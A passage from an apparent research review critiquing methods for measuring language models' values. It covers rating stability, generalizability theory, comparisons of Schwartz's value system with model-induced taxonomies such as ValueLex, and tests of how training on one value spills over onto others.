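More evidence is available on scores. *VALUEFLOW* reports a test in which several models rated how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, from −10 to 10, with 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers compared these ratings with scores based on rankings. For the rankings, they mostly showed a model two texts at a time and asked which expressed the value more strongly. They then gave each text $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ that best explained the results, assuming that

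$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

| Measure | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which models disagreed about support or opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Match with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Match with human labels on which of two texts is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

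The ratings' instability is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a single model's value scores. Rankings clearly helped, although some of the gain may come from averaging, since each ranked score combines several comparisons. But rankings place texts relative to each other, so if every text in a set strongly supported care, some would still come last. The researchers balanced texts for and against each value, which should reduce this problem, but scores from different sets still can't safely be compared.

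Aggregate scores can be much steadier than ratings of single texts. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit, each with five multiple-choice questions. Each option in a question represented a different Schwartz value, and a model's score for a value was how often it chose that value's option. The models also completed a standard questionnaire about their own values. Five models each rewrote the prompts, and across these versions the scores varied by 9.3% of their average for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the dilemmas.

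Wording may not explain the whole difference. One version of the questionnaire asked about the model's "personality" or "inclinations", another asked about its decision-making, and a third told it to answer like an individual reflecting on an internal state, so the versions arguably asked different questions. The dilemmas also produced far more answers to average.

Each model's questionnaire scores in English and Chinese correlated at 0.95 or higher, but the researchers didn't translate the dilemmas, so the finding doesn't extend to the models' advice. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had no significant effect on responses to the dilemmas in the four models they tested.

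Different models' scores on the dilemmas correlated at 0.99 to 1.00. Models with similar scores may still have made different choices, since two models could each choose security 30% of the time but in different dilemmas. The average scores of 47 people also correlated at 0.99 with the models' scores, which suggests that the options for some values were more sensible than the options for others. Individual people varied much more, but each answered only about 110 questions, while most models answered 15,000 with each prompt. The study's calculation allowed an error of up to 15 percentage points in each person's score for a value, so some of the apparent variation among people is noise.

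Changing the form of the answer can affect scores more than rewording the question. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values implied by small models' decisions in everyday dilemmas with the values the models put first in longer answers. The two correlated only weakly. This may be partly because they inferred values from choices in one case and from the order of arguments in the other. But they used the same method for answers with 5, 10 and 20 arguments, and the scores from 10 and 20 arguments still matched each other better than either matched the scores from 5. Stability tests with one-word answers may therefore not show how stable scores are in long conversations.

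### Separating chance from model differences

To find out what causes instability, researchers need to vary the model, prompt, sample and repeat in every combination. Suppose three models each build value taxonomies with three prompts, from three samples of conversations, and repeat each combination three times. That produces 81 taxonomies. The researchers then have the same 300 value labels sorted into each taxonomy and calculate the adjusted Rand index for every pair. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

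| What differs between the two taxonomies | Average index |
|---|---|
| Only the repeat | 0.80 |
| The sample | 0.74 |
| The prompt | 0.70 |
| The model | 0.55 |

Agreement between identical runs is 0.80, which is 0.20 short of perfect, and changing the model lowers it by a further 0.25, to 0.55. A researcher who had built only one taxonomy per model would have seen only the 0.55 and might have attributed the whole shortfall of 0.45 to the difference between models. To check whether the further drop is due to chance, the researchers could shuffle the models' names among taxonomies built with the same prompt and sample, recalculate the drop many times, and see how often it is at least as large as 0.25. An ordinary significance test would be wrong because it assumes the pairs are independent, and each taxonomy appears in 80 of them.

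The researchers should do the sorting twice, first with one outside coder using all 81 taxonomies and then with each model using its own. The first round compares only the categories. If agreement drops in the second round, the models also differ in how they apply their categories.

For scores, generalizability theory offers a similar method. Psychologists developed it to separate the sources of error in a measurement. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to model ratings of how appropriate 120 written requests are, using simulated data. Leaving out combined effects, such as a prompt that changes only one model's ratings, the error in a response's average score is

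$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{n_m n_q n_s n_r}$$

Each $n$ is the number of models, prompts, samples or repeats, and each $\sigma^2$ is the disagreement that factor causes about which responses score higher. (Kishore's example has no sample term, but a value study needs one if different samples produce different codebooks.) Adding repeats shrinks only the last term, so it can't remove disagreement between models or prompts.

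In Kishore's simulation, five runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, with alphas of 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when variation across prompts and models counted as error.

| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per response | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
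| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

The figures depend on how much disagreement Kishore built into the data, so a value study would have to estimate its own. With real data, the effect of changing the prompt varies. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares three prompting strategies and attributes little of the variation in model ratings to them, while rewording moved the ratings in *VALUEFLOW* by 3.6 points on average. Repeated runs are still necessary to measure random variation. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), ten identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash gave kappas from 0.36 to 0.47. *Introducing HALC* (2025), which tests 100 prompt variants with 50 repeats each, suggests that a few repeats are usually enough.

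Prompts used to test stability have to ask for the same thing. Kishore recommends varying only features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the instructions, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. Adding "include implied values" to a prompt changes what is measured, so a change in the results would be expected.

Reliability also depends on whether researchers want to generalize beyond the models they used. If they will always use the same three models, they can treat disagreement between those models as part of the measure, which raises the reliability of Kishore's 4 × 3 × 1 design from 0.93 to 0.98. If they want to generalize to any capable model, the estimate remains 0.93, and three models are too few to make it precise.

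### Stability from shared training

A taxonomy that survives all these changes may still be stable because the models were trained on similar text. Every large model's training data surely includes accounts of Schwartz's theory and many corporate lists that put integrity beside transparency, so models could reproduce those groupings whatever the conversations contained. Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't expose this problem, just as it wouldn't expose errors that the models share.

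Kishore's simulation, in which all three simulated models favoured longer requests, shows that reliability figures can miss a shared bias. The 4 × 3 × 1 design still reached a reliability of 0.93, and its average scores correlated at 0.88 with those of human raters. The bias appeared only in a separate check, where the models' scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length. Because all the models had the same bias, it counted as real variation between the requests and made the ratings look more reliable.

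To separate the influence of the text from that of training, researchers can change the text in a way that should change the taxonomy. For example, they could replace every conversation about health with one about competitive sport. Medical values such as "patient autonomy" should then shrink or disappear, and values such as "fair play" should appear. If several models still produce nearly the same taxonomy, that stability is a reason to trust it less, because it suggests the taxonomy comes from their training rather than from the text.

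## Human-derived and model-induced value systems compared

Psychologists built value taxonomies before language models existed, and they have tested the best-known one in dozens of countries. Researchers can compare a model's categories with these taxonomies as an external reference. The comparison can show which values each taxonomy misses and which taxonomy better describes what models do, but only if it favors neither from the start.

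### Rokeach's list and Schwartz's circle

Rokeach had people rank 36 values by their importance as guiding principles in life. Each value came with a short explanation, such as "Equality (brotherhood, equal opportunity for all)". Small changes in wording can alter what people rank. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes a Dutch version in which "Family Security" became just "the family".

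Rokeach found many links between people's value rankings and their attitudes and behaviour. But Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) note in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* that his list lacked a theory of how values relate to each other and evidence that it was complete.

Schwartz supplied a theory. He argued that values differ in the motives they express, and that acting on one motive can make it harder to act on another. In 1992 he proposed 11 types of value and tested them on 40 samples from 20 countries, mostly students and teachers. Ten could be told apart in most samples, while the eleventh, spirituality, did not emerge as a separate type. The ten form a circle with four regions:

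- openness to change: self-direction, stimulation and hedonism (which borders on self-enhancement)
- self-enhancement: achievement and power
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition
- self-transcendence: benevolence and universalism

Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones tend to conflict. To test this, researchers plot the survey items so that those with similar patterns of answers lie close together, then check whether the value types appear in the predicted order. Hanel and colleagues report that studies have supported the structure in more than 80 countries, and that researchers using picture-based surveys have found it in children as young as five.

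The evidence supports the order of Schwartz's values better than their division into ten. Schwartz compares values to the colour spectrum, which people can divide into few or many colours, and his revised theory has 19 types. *ValueBench* (2024) notes that others have split the ten into 20 or even 54. A model-induced taxonomy therefore gains little support from having the same number of categories as Schwartz's.

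### Starting from the dictionary

The psycho-lexical method starts with words instead of a theory. It assumes that people invent words for the differences that matter to them, so a dictionary should contain most important values. Researchers collect value words, remove obscure and redundant ones, and ask people how important each is to them. They then use factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that could explain why some ratings rise and fall together. If people who rate "order" highly also tend to rate "punctuality" highly, the two words probably belong to the same factor. A word's loading measures how strongly it is associated with a factor.

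The lexical method has produced different results in different countries. Walter Renner's 2003 study in Austria found five broad factors, including religiosity, which resembles the type dropped from Schwartz's list. A 2008 Dutch study by Boele De Raad and Jan Pieter van Oudenhoven found eight. In 2016, De Raad and colleagues compared lexical taxonomies from the Netherlands, Austria and Spain, and argued that the method could overcome problems with starting from a theory. Schwartz largely dismissed those problems in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017) and pointed to links between their findings and his theory. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues replied in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* (2017), which discusses how well each approach covers the domain of values.

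Human taxonomies vary with the language, the word list and the method. The Dutch and Austrian taxonomies both differ from Schwartz's, so a difference from Schwartz's doesn't by itself count against a model's taxonomy.

### Asking models for their values

Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build a value system for language models in *Beyond Human Norms*. Their method, ValueLex, adapts the lexical approach by asking models which words describe their values. They put 15 differently worded requests to more than 30 models and varied settings such as temperature to create 525 "respondents". The answers contained 43,884 words, but only 197 distinct value terms. Factor analysis grouped words that tended to appear together, clustering refined the groups by meaning, and GPT-4 named them. There were three main dimensions:

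- competence, with words such as "accuracy", "efficiency" and "helpful"
- character, with words such as "empathy", "kindness" and "altruism"
- integrity, with words such as "transparency", "fairness" and "accountability"

Biedma and colleagues conclude that language models have a structured value system that differs from people's, but their three dimensions may mostly describe how developers train assistants to talk about themselves. When the researchers ran the procedure on models not yet trained to follow instructions, those models produced 564 distinct words, which formed four dimensions resembling Schwartz's. One of these models listed family, money and faith, while an instruction-trained model listed confidentiality, competence and objectivity.

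The 525 respondents also provide less evidence than 525 people would, because one model run at several temperatures counts as several respondents.

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025) later used this system in *Value Compass Benchmarks*, which scores 33 models on Schwartz's ten values, five moral foundations, ValueLex's six subdimensions and six kinds of safety risk. The platform generates separate test questions for each dimension, so its scores can't show whether the ValueLex dimensions describe models better than Schwartz's values do.

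### Finding values in what models write

Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on what models say about themselves. Their Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach has five steps:

1. They gathered text written by language models from earlier projects, and had a model extract short statements from it, such as "Preference for a creative job over a highly structured one".
2. Kaleido, which had learned its value vocabulary from GPT-4, named the values behind each statement. Together with the words from ValueLex, this gave 127,407 labels, of which 1,183 were distinct.
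3. They removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent label in each case. This left 123 values.
4. They wrote one advice-seeking question for each value and put all 123 to 33 models, each under 21 prompts. Another model then scored how far the answers supported or opposed each value.
5. They reduced the scores to five factors with principal component analysis, a common form of dimensionality reduction.

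They dropped some values to get a clearer pattern, and the final system contains 92 of the 123.

| Factor | Values | Strongest examples | Cronbach's alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Rule-following | 15 | realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 | 0.26 |
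| Self-competence | 6 | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Rationality | 4 | objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the values in a factor rise and fall together. All five factors pass the usual threshold of 0.7. But alpha also rises with the number of values. For $k$ values with an average correlation of $\bar r$, its standardized form is

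$$\alpha=\frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

Solving this for $\bar r$ gives the last column of the table. Rationality has the lowest alpha, but its four values are, if anything, more closely related than the 43 in social responsibility.

Nearly half of the final values fall under social responsibility, a mixed group that includes "honesty", "accuracy", "knowledge", "professionalism", "teamwork" and "environmental sustainability". These values may be grouped together because models that write thoughtful answers really show all of them, or because the scoring model gave high marks for every admirable value whenever an answer sounded thoughtful. People would need to score some of the same answers to determine which explanation is right.

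### Do the two systems agree?

ValueLex and the newer approach both induced a value system from language models, so comparing them is a rough test of whether such systems converge. Nine of the words that Biedma and colleagues give as examples also appear among the newer approach's 92 values, some in a slightly different form.

| Words | ValueLex | Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach |
|---|---|---|
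| accuracy, knowledge | Competence | Social responsibility |
| efficiency, reliability | Competence | Rule-following |
| empathy | Character | Social responsibility |
| transparency, unbiased, accessibility, justice | Integrity | Social responsibility |

The adjusted Rand index for these nine words is about 0.07, where random groupings would average 0. Nine words are too few for a firm estimate, and they are only the ones Biedma and colleagues chose as examples. Still, factors with similar names can cover different values. Competence in ValueLex mainly covers giving accurate and useful answers, while self-competence in the newer system covers confidence, achievement and recognition.

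Ye and colleagues included the ValueLex words in their starting material, so the two studies are not independent. Agreement between the studies would have been weak evidence for either system, and their disagreement despite the overlap is a bad sign.

The disagreement may come from how the studies grouped values. ValueLex grouped words that models list together, while Ye and colleagues grouped values whose scores rise and fall together across answers. To test ValueLex's method, Ye and colleagues matched each of its words to the nearest of Schwartz's ten values. The resulting correlations mostly contradicted Schwartz's circular arrangement of those values, which they took as evidence against the method. But they also argue that models need their own value system because human ones may not fit them. If so, the mismatch could reflect a real difference between models and humans rather than an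 error in the method.

### Which system fits the scores better?

Ye and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis to compare their five factors with Schwartz's values. In this method, researchers specify in advance which values belong to which factor, then measure how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations in the data. An embedding model assigned the values to Schwartz's four regions or ten types.

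| | Schwartz, four regions | Schwartz, ten types | New system, five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (CFI), higher is better | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), lower is better | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

They conclude that the new system fits better, but it does so only on the first measure. None of the three comes close to the usual CFI standard of 0.90, and none meets the usual RMSEA standard of no more than about 0.06 or 0.08.

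The two indices answer different questions. Let $\chi^2$ measure the mismatch between the predicted and observed correlations, $df$ the degrees of freedom (the number of independent ways the model could fail to fit) and $n$ the number of observations. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which all the values are unrelated. When there is some misfit,

$$\text{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2-df}{df\,(n-1)}},\qquad \text{CFI}=1-\frac{\chi^2-df}{\chi^2_0-df_0}$$

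RMSEA measures how much misfit is left. CFI measures how much the model improves on the baseline, so it is easier to score well when the values are strongly correlated to begin with. With this many values, $df$ and $df_0$ are almost equal, and the baseline's own RMSEA is roughly

$$\text{RMSEA}_0\approx\frac{\text{RMSEA}}{\sqrt{1-\text{CFI}}}$$

That comes to about 0.21 for the new system and 0.15 for Schwartz's four regions. The correlations were stronger in the new system, and slightly more misfit remained after fitting. Its higher CFI may therefore be due more to which values it includes than to how it groups them.

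The published figures also suggest that the two systems were tested on different sets of values. Ye and colleagues report AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise a model for its number of free parameters, $k$. BIC exceeds AIC by $k(\ln n-2)$. If $n$ is 693, the number of combinations of model and prompt, then $k$ is about 252 for Schwartz's four regions and 194 for the new system, which are the numbers of parameters that 123 and 92 values would require. It seems that the test of Schwartz's regions included the 31 values that Ye and colleagues had dropped from their own system for fitting poorly. AIC and BIC can't fairly compare models of different variables, so the new system's lower scores on both are not evidence in its favour.

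Other choices also favoured the new system. Its terms came from text written by language models, and some, such as "logic" and "user-centered", have no natural place in Schwartz's theory. An embedding model still has to place them somewhere, and each misplaced term makes Schwartz's system look worse. The analysis also puts each value in only one group, although Schwartz's neighbouring types overlap.

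The choice of prompts may have favoured Schwartz's value system, because 20 of the 21 were value-anchoring prompts, which steer models towards his values. Ye and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the structure, because favouring one value doesn't change how values relate to each other. But if a prompt makes a model both bolder and less cautious, it adds to the correlation between boldness and caution. Much of the variation among the 693 model-prompt combinations probably comes from the value-anchoring prompts.

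### Predicting which model is safer

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a model's values predict its safety. They gave models prompts from a safety benchmark, measured the values in the answers, and trained a simple classifier to identify which of two models had the higher safety score, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Value system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New system, five factors | 87% ± 9 |
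| Schwartz, four regions | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz, ten types | 74% ± 16 |

The spreads are wide compared with the differences. The result for Schwartz's ten types is also odd, because the four regions are broader groupings of the same ten. A classifier given all ten should do about as well as one given four, unless it has too few examples and learns from noise. The paper lists safety scores for 17 models. If those were the models used, they form only 136 pairs, and each model appears in 16 of them. Some of the new system's lead over the ten types could then come from having half as many categories.

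"Prediction" also overstates the result, because both the safety scores and the value measurements depend on answers to the benchmark's prompts. A refusal to help with a crime improves a model's safety score and also counts as rule-following in the value measurements. A stronger test would measure values in ordinary conversations and use them to predict safety on separate prompts.

The classifier associated social responsibility, rule-following and rationality with safety, and risk-taking and self-competence with a lack of it. But when Ye and colleagues used human preference data to set a training target, the target favoured self-competence as strongly as possible. People may like confident answers that come from less safe models, although a factor with six values is weak evidence for this.

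In the training experiment, the new system scored −1.26 for harmlessness and 2.16 for helpfulness, while Schwartz's ten types scored −1.40 and 2.13 with the same value evaluator. The new system did better on both, but the table gives no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether a second training run would reproduce the gap.

Ye and colleagues also report that models whose value scores changed little between the two sets of prompts mentioned earlier (0.87 average correlation) tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.73 between consistency and safety across the 17 models. That correlation depends on Vicuna 7B, the first Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, which were both the least consistent and the least safe. Among the other 14 models, it is about zero.

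### What each list leaves out

Ye and colleagues checked coverage on 512 conversations between people and chatbots, on four kinds of topic that seemed likely to involve values. Every conversation matched at least six of their 123 values, while 93% matched at least one of Schwartz's ten.

A list with 12 times as many entries should match more conversations, whatever its quality. The matching was also generous, since the average conversation matched 47.6 of the 123 values, or 39%. If matches were independent, ten values picked at random from the list would cover about 99% of conversations. The real figure would be lower because matches are surely not independent, but repeatedly drawing ten values at random would have given a much fairer comparison with Schwartz. By this test, even 93% looks like good coverage for a list of ten.

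The values that assistants express most often are better evidence that Schwartz's list has gaps. In the Anthropic study, Huang and colleagues found that practical values made up 31.4% of all value occurrences and epistemic values 22.2%. Helpfulness fits under benevolence, but "clarity" and "thoroughness" have no obvious place among Schwartz's ten values. The five factors also suggest a gap, because rationality has no correlation above 0.47 with any of Schwartz's values. Social responsibility, rule-following and self-competence each correlate at 0.62 or more with at least one of them, and risk-taking correlates at −0.78 with security.

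People have epistemic values too. In the 1920s the philosopher Eduard Spranger described six types of person, including a "theoretical" type who strives for knowledge and truth. Hanel and colleagues note that Schwartz's values don't explicitly separate out this intellectual orientation, but Rokeach's list included "logical" and "intellectual". The values people name also depend on what they are asked. Few people would name thoroughness as a guiding principle in life, but many would want it from an accountant. Truthfulness also came up in about half of the answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded. Much of the gap between the lists may arise because the human-derived lists cover how to live and the model-induced ones cover how to do a job.

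Model-induced lists have gaps too. Ye and colleagues report that the ValueLex words lack achievement, self-direction and hedonism. Their method compares names by embedding similarity, which can miss close matches. Biedma and colleagues' examples include "freedom", which is close to what Schwartz means by self-direction. The omission of hedonism is more convincing, because an assistant asked for its values is unlikely to mention pleasure. It may still encourage a user to take a job they enjoy, and a coder without a hedonism category would have to put that advice under another value.

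### Schwartz's values in current models

Researchers still use Schwartz's system for recent models, partly because it allows comparison with people. *Value Portrait* uses people's responses rather than a model's judgment to link test items to values. People rated how closely each item matched their own thoughts, and the researchers correlated those ratings with the raters' value scores. Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction ranked above tradition, power and achievement.

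Models' value rankings can change with the setting. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models' answers to a standard Schwartz questionnaire with their responses to concrete conflicts. One scenario sets security against self-direction by asking about mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. Compared with the questionnaire, benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, while conformity and power fell in nine and universalism fell in eight. GPT-4o wrote the questions and scored the answers, but its scores agreed with three human annotators' scores about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

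The study shows that the ten categories can detect changes in current models. It can't show that they are the right ten, because every scenario and score uses them. It also pairs conflicting values from opposite sides of the circle of human values, so it assumes, for example, that achievement opposes benevolence. In Ye and colleagues' data, self-competence and social responsibility had a weak positive correlation of 0.16, which suggests this assumption may not hold for assistants.

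In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They converted both sets of answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range, and most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

The position of the models' cluster is more informative than its tightness. More than half of the 21 models in the main table varied less than any national group. A model answering repeatedly is more like one person than a country, though, and one person would also vary less. The models' distance from people may reflect different values or a different way of answering surveys. If models agree with almost any admirable statement, their scores will fall outside the human range even if their advice resembles what people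 would give. Researchers could check this by testing whether the survey questions correlate in models as they do in people. If they don't, a score on "benevolence" means something different for models than for people.

### Which comparisons are fair?

A fair comparison applies both systems to the same texts, with the same coders and the same number of categories in each system. Every published comparison fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

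| Comparison | Same texts | Same coder | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system and Schwartz: fit | Yes | Yes | 5 against 4 or 10, apparently with different values |
| New system and Schwartz: safety | Yes | Yes | 5 against 4 or 10 |
| New system and Schwartz: coverage | Yes | Yes | 123 against 10 |
| ValueLex and Schwartz in *Value Compass Benchmarks* | No | Yes | 6 against 10 |
| ValueLex and the new system | No | No | 3 against 5 |

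The safety comparison between five factors and four regions is the closest to fair. In that comparison, the new system leads by 6 points, with spreads of 9 and 15.

Comparisons of human value systems can also favour the system with more values. Hanel and colleagues gave 271 psychology students seven value questionnaires and measured their prosocial behaviour, mental health and environmental behaviour. Using the same people and outcomes for every questionnaire was a good design. Only three questionnaires were reliable enough to analyse, and Schwartz's 19 values were the strongest predictor. But in a regression with 236 people, 19 meaningless predictors would explain about 8% of the variation by chance, while six would explain less than 3%. Researchers can avoid giving larger systems this advantage by testing each system on people or models they didn't use to fit the regression.

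For language models, researchers could take answers from models that played no part in building either system, and have both people and an unrelated model code those answers using equally detailed codebooks. They could compare Schwartz's four regions with a four-factor version of the new system, and his 19 types with a 19-category version. The individual values should come from a pool that favours neither system, such as half from dictionaries and half from model-written text, and any rule for dropping values should apply to both. Random groupings of the same values would provide a baseline. If arbitrary sets of five categories could pick the safer model 80% of the time, an accuracy of 87% would be weak evidence for the five that Ye and colleagues found.

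## Testing the categories against behaviour and training effects

Two taxonomies can divide the same values differently and both look sensible. Researchers can choose between them by testing which better predicts results that don't depend on the judgment of the model that created it. Suppose Claude labels some preference pairs "candour" and others "tact", and a developer trains one model on each set. People who don't know which model is which then count how often each corrects users' mistakes. If the candour model corrects them clearly more often, that is strong evidence that Claude's labels reflect a real difference in the data, because arbitrary labels would probably have failed this test. Claude didn't do the counting, so its habits of description can't explain the result.

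### Criterion and construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain when a single outcome is enough to validate a test. A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an independent measure of the outcome that matters. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but will still use a block test if it predicts job performance.

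Many concepts, such as honesty, can't be checked against a single behaviour or outcome. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures such a concept, and researchers have to argue for it from several results together. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the test is only used to predict sweating. Researchers who call it a test of anxiety also have to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Their case is stronger if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness but not with the students' career aims.

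Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a concept to observations and to other concepts. For "candour", a small network might predict that the label goes with more corrections of users' mistakes, becomes rarer when a developer tells the assistant to be reassuring, and is unrelated to reply length.

The criterion used to validate a test can be as doubtful as the test itself. A psychiatrist might rate a patient as rigid partly for straightening a desk blotter, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than the test score. A language model's score for "humility" can have the same problem. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on construct validation, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

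### Training on one value and testing the others

Training a model on one value can change its other values. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Chen and Shen's *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) proposes a way to measure such trade-offs. Liu and colleagues asked whether researchers can predict these trade-offs before training.

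The experiment started from four open-weight models, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen. Each training run targeted one value and used either preference pairs or example conversations. The main comparison covers the 49 values with enough data for both kinds of training, which makes 392 trained models. Each trained model then faced scenarios that set two values against each other, and a language model scored how far its actions followed each of 66 values. Each value came up in about 340 scenarios on average.

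If the original model's average score for a value is $a$ (from 0 to 1) and the trained model's is $a'$, the effect of training is

$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so $G$ is 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

The average effect on the targeted value was between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the model and method. In the preference training of the smaller Qwen model, it was 0.33. The other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18, and in the worst case a value lost 79% of its original score.

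For each pair of values, the researchers compared this spillover with how similar the two had looked beforehand. Similarity between written definitions barely predicted spillover, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.45 for similarity between activation-based vectors, which come from responses that support or oppose each value. The sentence-embedding model explains only part of the weak result for definitions, because the same model did substantially better with example responses. A definition of "respecting user autonomy" leaves out much of what a response has to do in practice, and the one- to four-word labels in the Anthropic study leave out even more.

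A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. Liu and colleagues give 0.89 as the ceiling for any similarity measure, because similarity is the same in both directions and spillover isn't. They calculated it by comparing each table of effects with the average of the table and its mirror image. Each average includes the value it is compared with, along with that value's noise, which inflates the ceiling. A more useful benchmark may be how well the effects in one training experiment predict those in another, where the average correlation is 0.76. The project's earlier *May research note* used a benchmark of this kind and reported a correlation of 0.32 against a ceiling of about 0.63.

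The average correlation of 0.76 combines about 0.91 between experiments that used the same training method and only about 0.65 between experiments that used different methods. Within each method, all four models learned from the same data, so spillover seems to depend heavily on which examples are used to represent a value. If the preferred responses for "honest creative feedback" are also shorter, training on them will reduce padding even if the two values are otherwise unconnected. *Where do LLM values come from*, a separate study, likewise reports that researchers can predict changes in behaviour but have to watch for confounders.

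Liu and colleagues also tested a different outcome, resistance to violating trained values. They trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values and measured each set's coherence as the average similarity of its values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation, had the user say "Tell me more", and checked whether the model went along with it. Models trained on more coherent sets resisted better. The correlation was 0.43 when they measured coherence with activation-based vectors and 0.12 when they used definitions.

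With only 64 models, the 95% confidence intervals for these two figures overlap (roughly 0.2 to 0.6 and −0.1 to 0.4), though the gap was wider on two other measures of resistance. Coherent sets may also give a model more practice at one behaviour, since six similar values provide 12,000 examples of nearly the same behaviour, while six unrelated values provide only 2,000 examples of each. The researchers adjusted for how well each model followed its values before the inserted reply, but the extra practice could still make a behaviour harder to dislodge.

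### Scoring whole taxonomies

A taxonomy that reflects training effects should put values with similar effects in the same category. Liu and colleagues tested this for ValueMap, their name for the method that produced the groups attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. They described each of the 49 trained values by its effects on all 66, then measured the grouping with a silhouette score. For one value, let $x$ be its average distance from the other members of its group, and $y$ its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

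$$s=\frac{y-x}{\max(x,y)}$$

If $x$ is 0.4 and $y$ is 0.5, the silhouette is 0.2. A negative silhouette means the value is closer to another group than to its own. The taxonomy's score, $S$, is the average silhouette over all values.

The score that luck alone would produce depends on the number and size of the groups. To correct for this, the researchers drew 2,000 random groupings with the same group sizes and calculated the adjusted silhouette score:

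$$S^*=\frac{S-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random groupings' scores. A result of 0 is no better than chance, and a result of 2 is two standard deviations better.

| Training results | ValueMap | LitmusValues | Values in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, range over four models | 2.15–3.02 | 1.50–2.12 | 0.93–1.11 |
| Example conversations, range over four models | 1.51–2.31 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.40–0.83 |
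| All eight experiments together | 2.61 | 1.62 | 0.95 |

If random scores follow a bell curve, about one random grouping in 220 would score as well as ValueMap, which scored 2.61. About one in 19 would match LitmusValues, which has 16 classes, and about one in 6 would match the Anthropic taxonomy. ValueMap scored highest in all eight experiments, but its lead over LitmusValues was narrow on the larger Olmo model trained with preference pairs (2.15 against 2.12).

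The Anthropic taxonomy's low score of 0.95 may be partly unfair. Liu and colleagues sorted the 49 values by each taxonomy's original method, and they describe Anthropic's method as clustering with sentence embeddings. In the original study, however, Claude made the final assignments. If the comparison left out Claude's step, the score is for a simpler version of the taxonomy.

An Olmo model supplied the vectors for ValueMap and didn't score the results, so the test avoids the simplest kind of circularity. But Qwen-3.6-27B labelled the preference pairs, wrote the example conversations and test scenarios, and scored the outcomes. If Qwen gave any short answer credit for both "no preachy tone" and "no unnecessary padding", training on one value would raise the score for the other, and the two would seem to be linked in the trained models. People would need to score a sample of the replies to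 show how much of the spillover exists only in Qwen's judgments.

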